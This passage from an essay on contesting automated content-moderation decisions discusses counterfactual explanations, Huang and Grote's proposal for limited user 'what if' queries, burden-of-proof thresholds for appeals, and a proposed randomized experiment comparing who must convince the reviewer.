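To contest a decision, a user might need to learn that something affected it that should not have. For instance, an Arabic speaker would have a strong complaint if the same words in English would have stayed up. But many counterfactuals are true of any decision, and the platform chooses which to show. Its interests are opposed to the user's, so it could pick the least embarrassing. Checking suspicious features one at a time is also not enough. Huang and Grote imagine a rejected applicant who would have got an interview as a white man,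 although changing race or sex alone would have made no difference. With three such features there are seven combinations to check, and with ten there are 1,023.

Other mistakes require different information. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the wrong income on file, the simplest remedy is to show the applicant the file. The café owner mainly needs to know that the software treated her as the author of the threat.

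A model that is right in general can also be wrong about one person. In Huang and Grote's example, a model predicts that a vegan is at risk of chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. But he has thalassemia, and his problem is too much iron. If the model is 95% accurate, he has to show that he is among the 5% it gets wrong. The café owner is in the same position, because threatening words usually come from the person who posts them.

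Huang and Grote propose letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with a case worker to help choose them. The limit protects data privacy and makes the model harder to copy. On a platform, it would also slow down spammers looking for wording that gets through. Case workers would be expensive, and Huang and Grote leave open how much cost is tolerable.

They put the burden of detecting an error on the person affected, while developers have to show that the model as a whole is reliable. The person's burden is bearable because contesting a decision requires evidence only of a serious possibility of error. That is enough to trigger a review, but not to overturn the decision.

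The lower standard makes practical sense because the platform holds the file and the score, and a review is when somebody looks at them. A user who had to prove the mistake before getting a review would need the review's result first.

The earlier arithmetic on thresholds also supports this. With the same costs as before, a cheap review is worthwhile once the chance of a mistake exceeds 2.5%, while restoring the post without a review is worthwhile only above 20%. A user who has shown a 10% chance of a mistake should therefore get a review, but her post should not be restored yet. Reviewers make mistakes and may defer to the AI system, which raises the review threshold, but it would have to rise eightfold to reach 20%.

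### An experiment on the burden of proof

None of these researchers varied the burden of persuasion. *AppealMod* changed who had to produce information and did not measure trust. The maze experiment changed fees and remedies, and it used a computer that always had the correct answer. It is therefore still an open question whether users trust a platform more when it has to convince the reviewer.

A platform could find out by assigning appeals at random to two rules. A reviewer who does not know which rule applies reads the post and the user's explanation, and records how likely a violation is. Software then applies the rule, and the user gets the result with a sentence on who had to convince whom. The six questions have nearly the same answers in both groups, so any difference in trust must come from the burden or from its effect on the result:

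| Question | User must convince | Platform must convince |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act first? | The user appeals | The same |
| Who must produce evidence? | The platform supplies the post and its reason; the user can add context | The same |
| How sure must the decider be? | The post returns only if the reviewer is at least 70% sure it complied | The post stays down only if the reviewer is at least 70% sure it broke the rule |
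| What happens on silence? | If the user adds no context, the reviewer decides on the post alone | The same |
| Who reviews? | A person who does not know the rule | The same |
| Who pays? | The platform pays for the review; more mistakes fall on users | The platform pays for the review; more mistakes fall on people who see the post |

The two rules give the same result when the reviewer rates a violation at most 30% or at least 70% likely, so a difference in trust between the groups in those cases is the effect of the procedure itself. Between 30% and 70%, the post stays down in one group and is restored in the other, so the difference also includes the effect of winning. This design avoids the problem with comparing losers because the reviewer's blind rating identifies users with equally strong cases in both groups.

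Users who clearly lose their appeals are the most interesting, since procedural justice is supposed to matter to them. The researchers would need about 400 of them in each group to answer a survey to have an 80% chance of detecting a small effect (a fifth of a standard deviation). If 40% of appeals were clear losses and one in ten of those users replied, that would take 10,000 appeals per group. YouTube received that many complaints in the EU roughly every six hours in late 2025.

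Users who lose an appeal may ignore a survey, so the platform should also record whether they post again. It should survey the people who reported the posts too, because a rule that pleases speakers might reduce trust among those they upset. A separate panel with more time and evidence would need to check a sample of the results to see whether the lighter burden of proof corrects mistakes or mostly brings back violations.

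In this design, users learn the rule only after they have appealed, so the rule can't affect who appeals. A second experiment could put the same sentence in the removal notice and count the appeals. Telling users earlier might matter more, because most people with a wrongful removal never appeal, and some of them might if they knew the platform had to prove its case.
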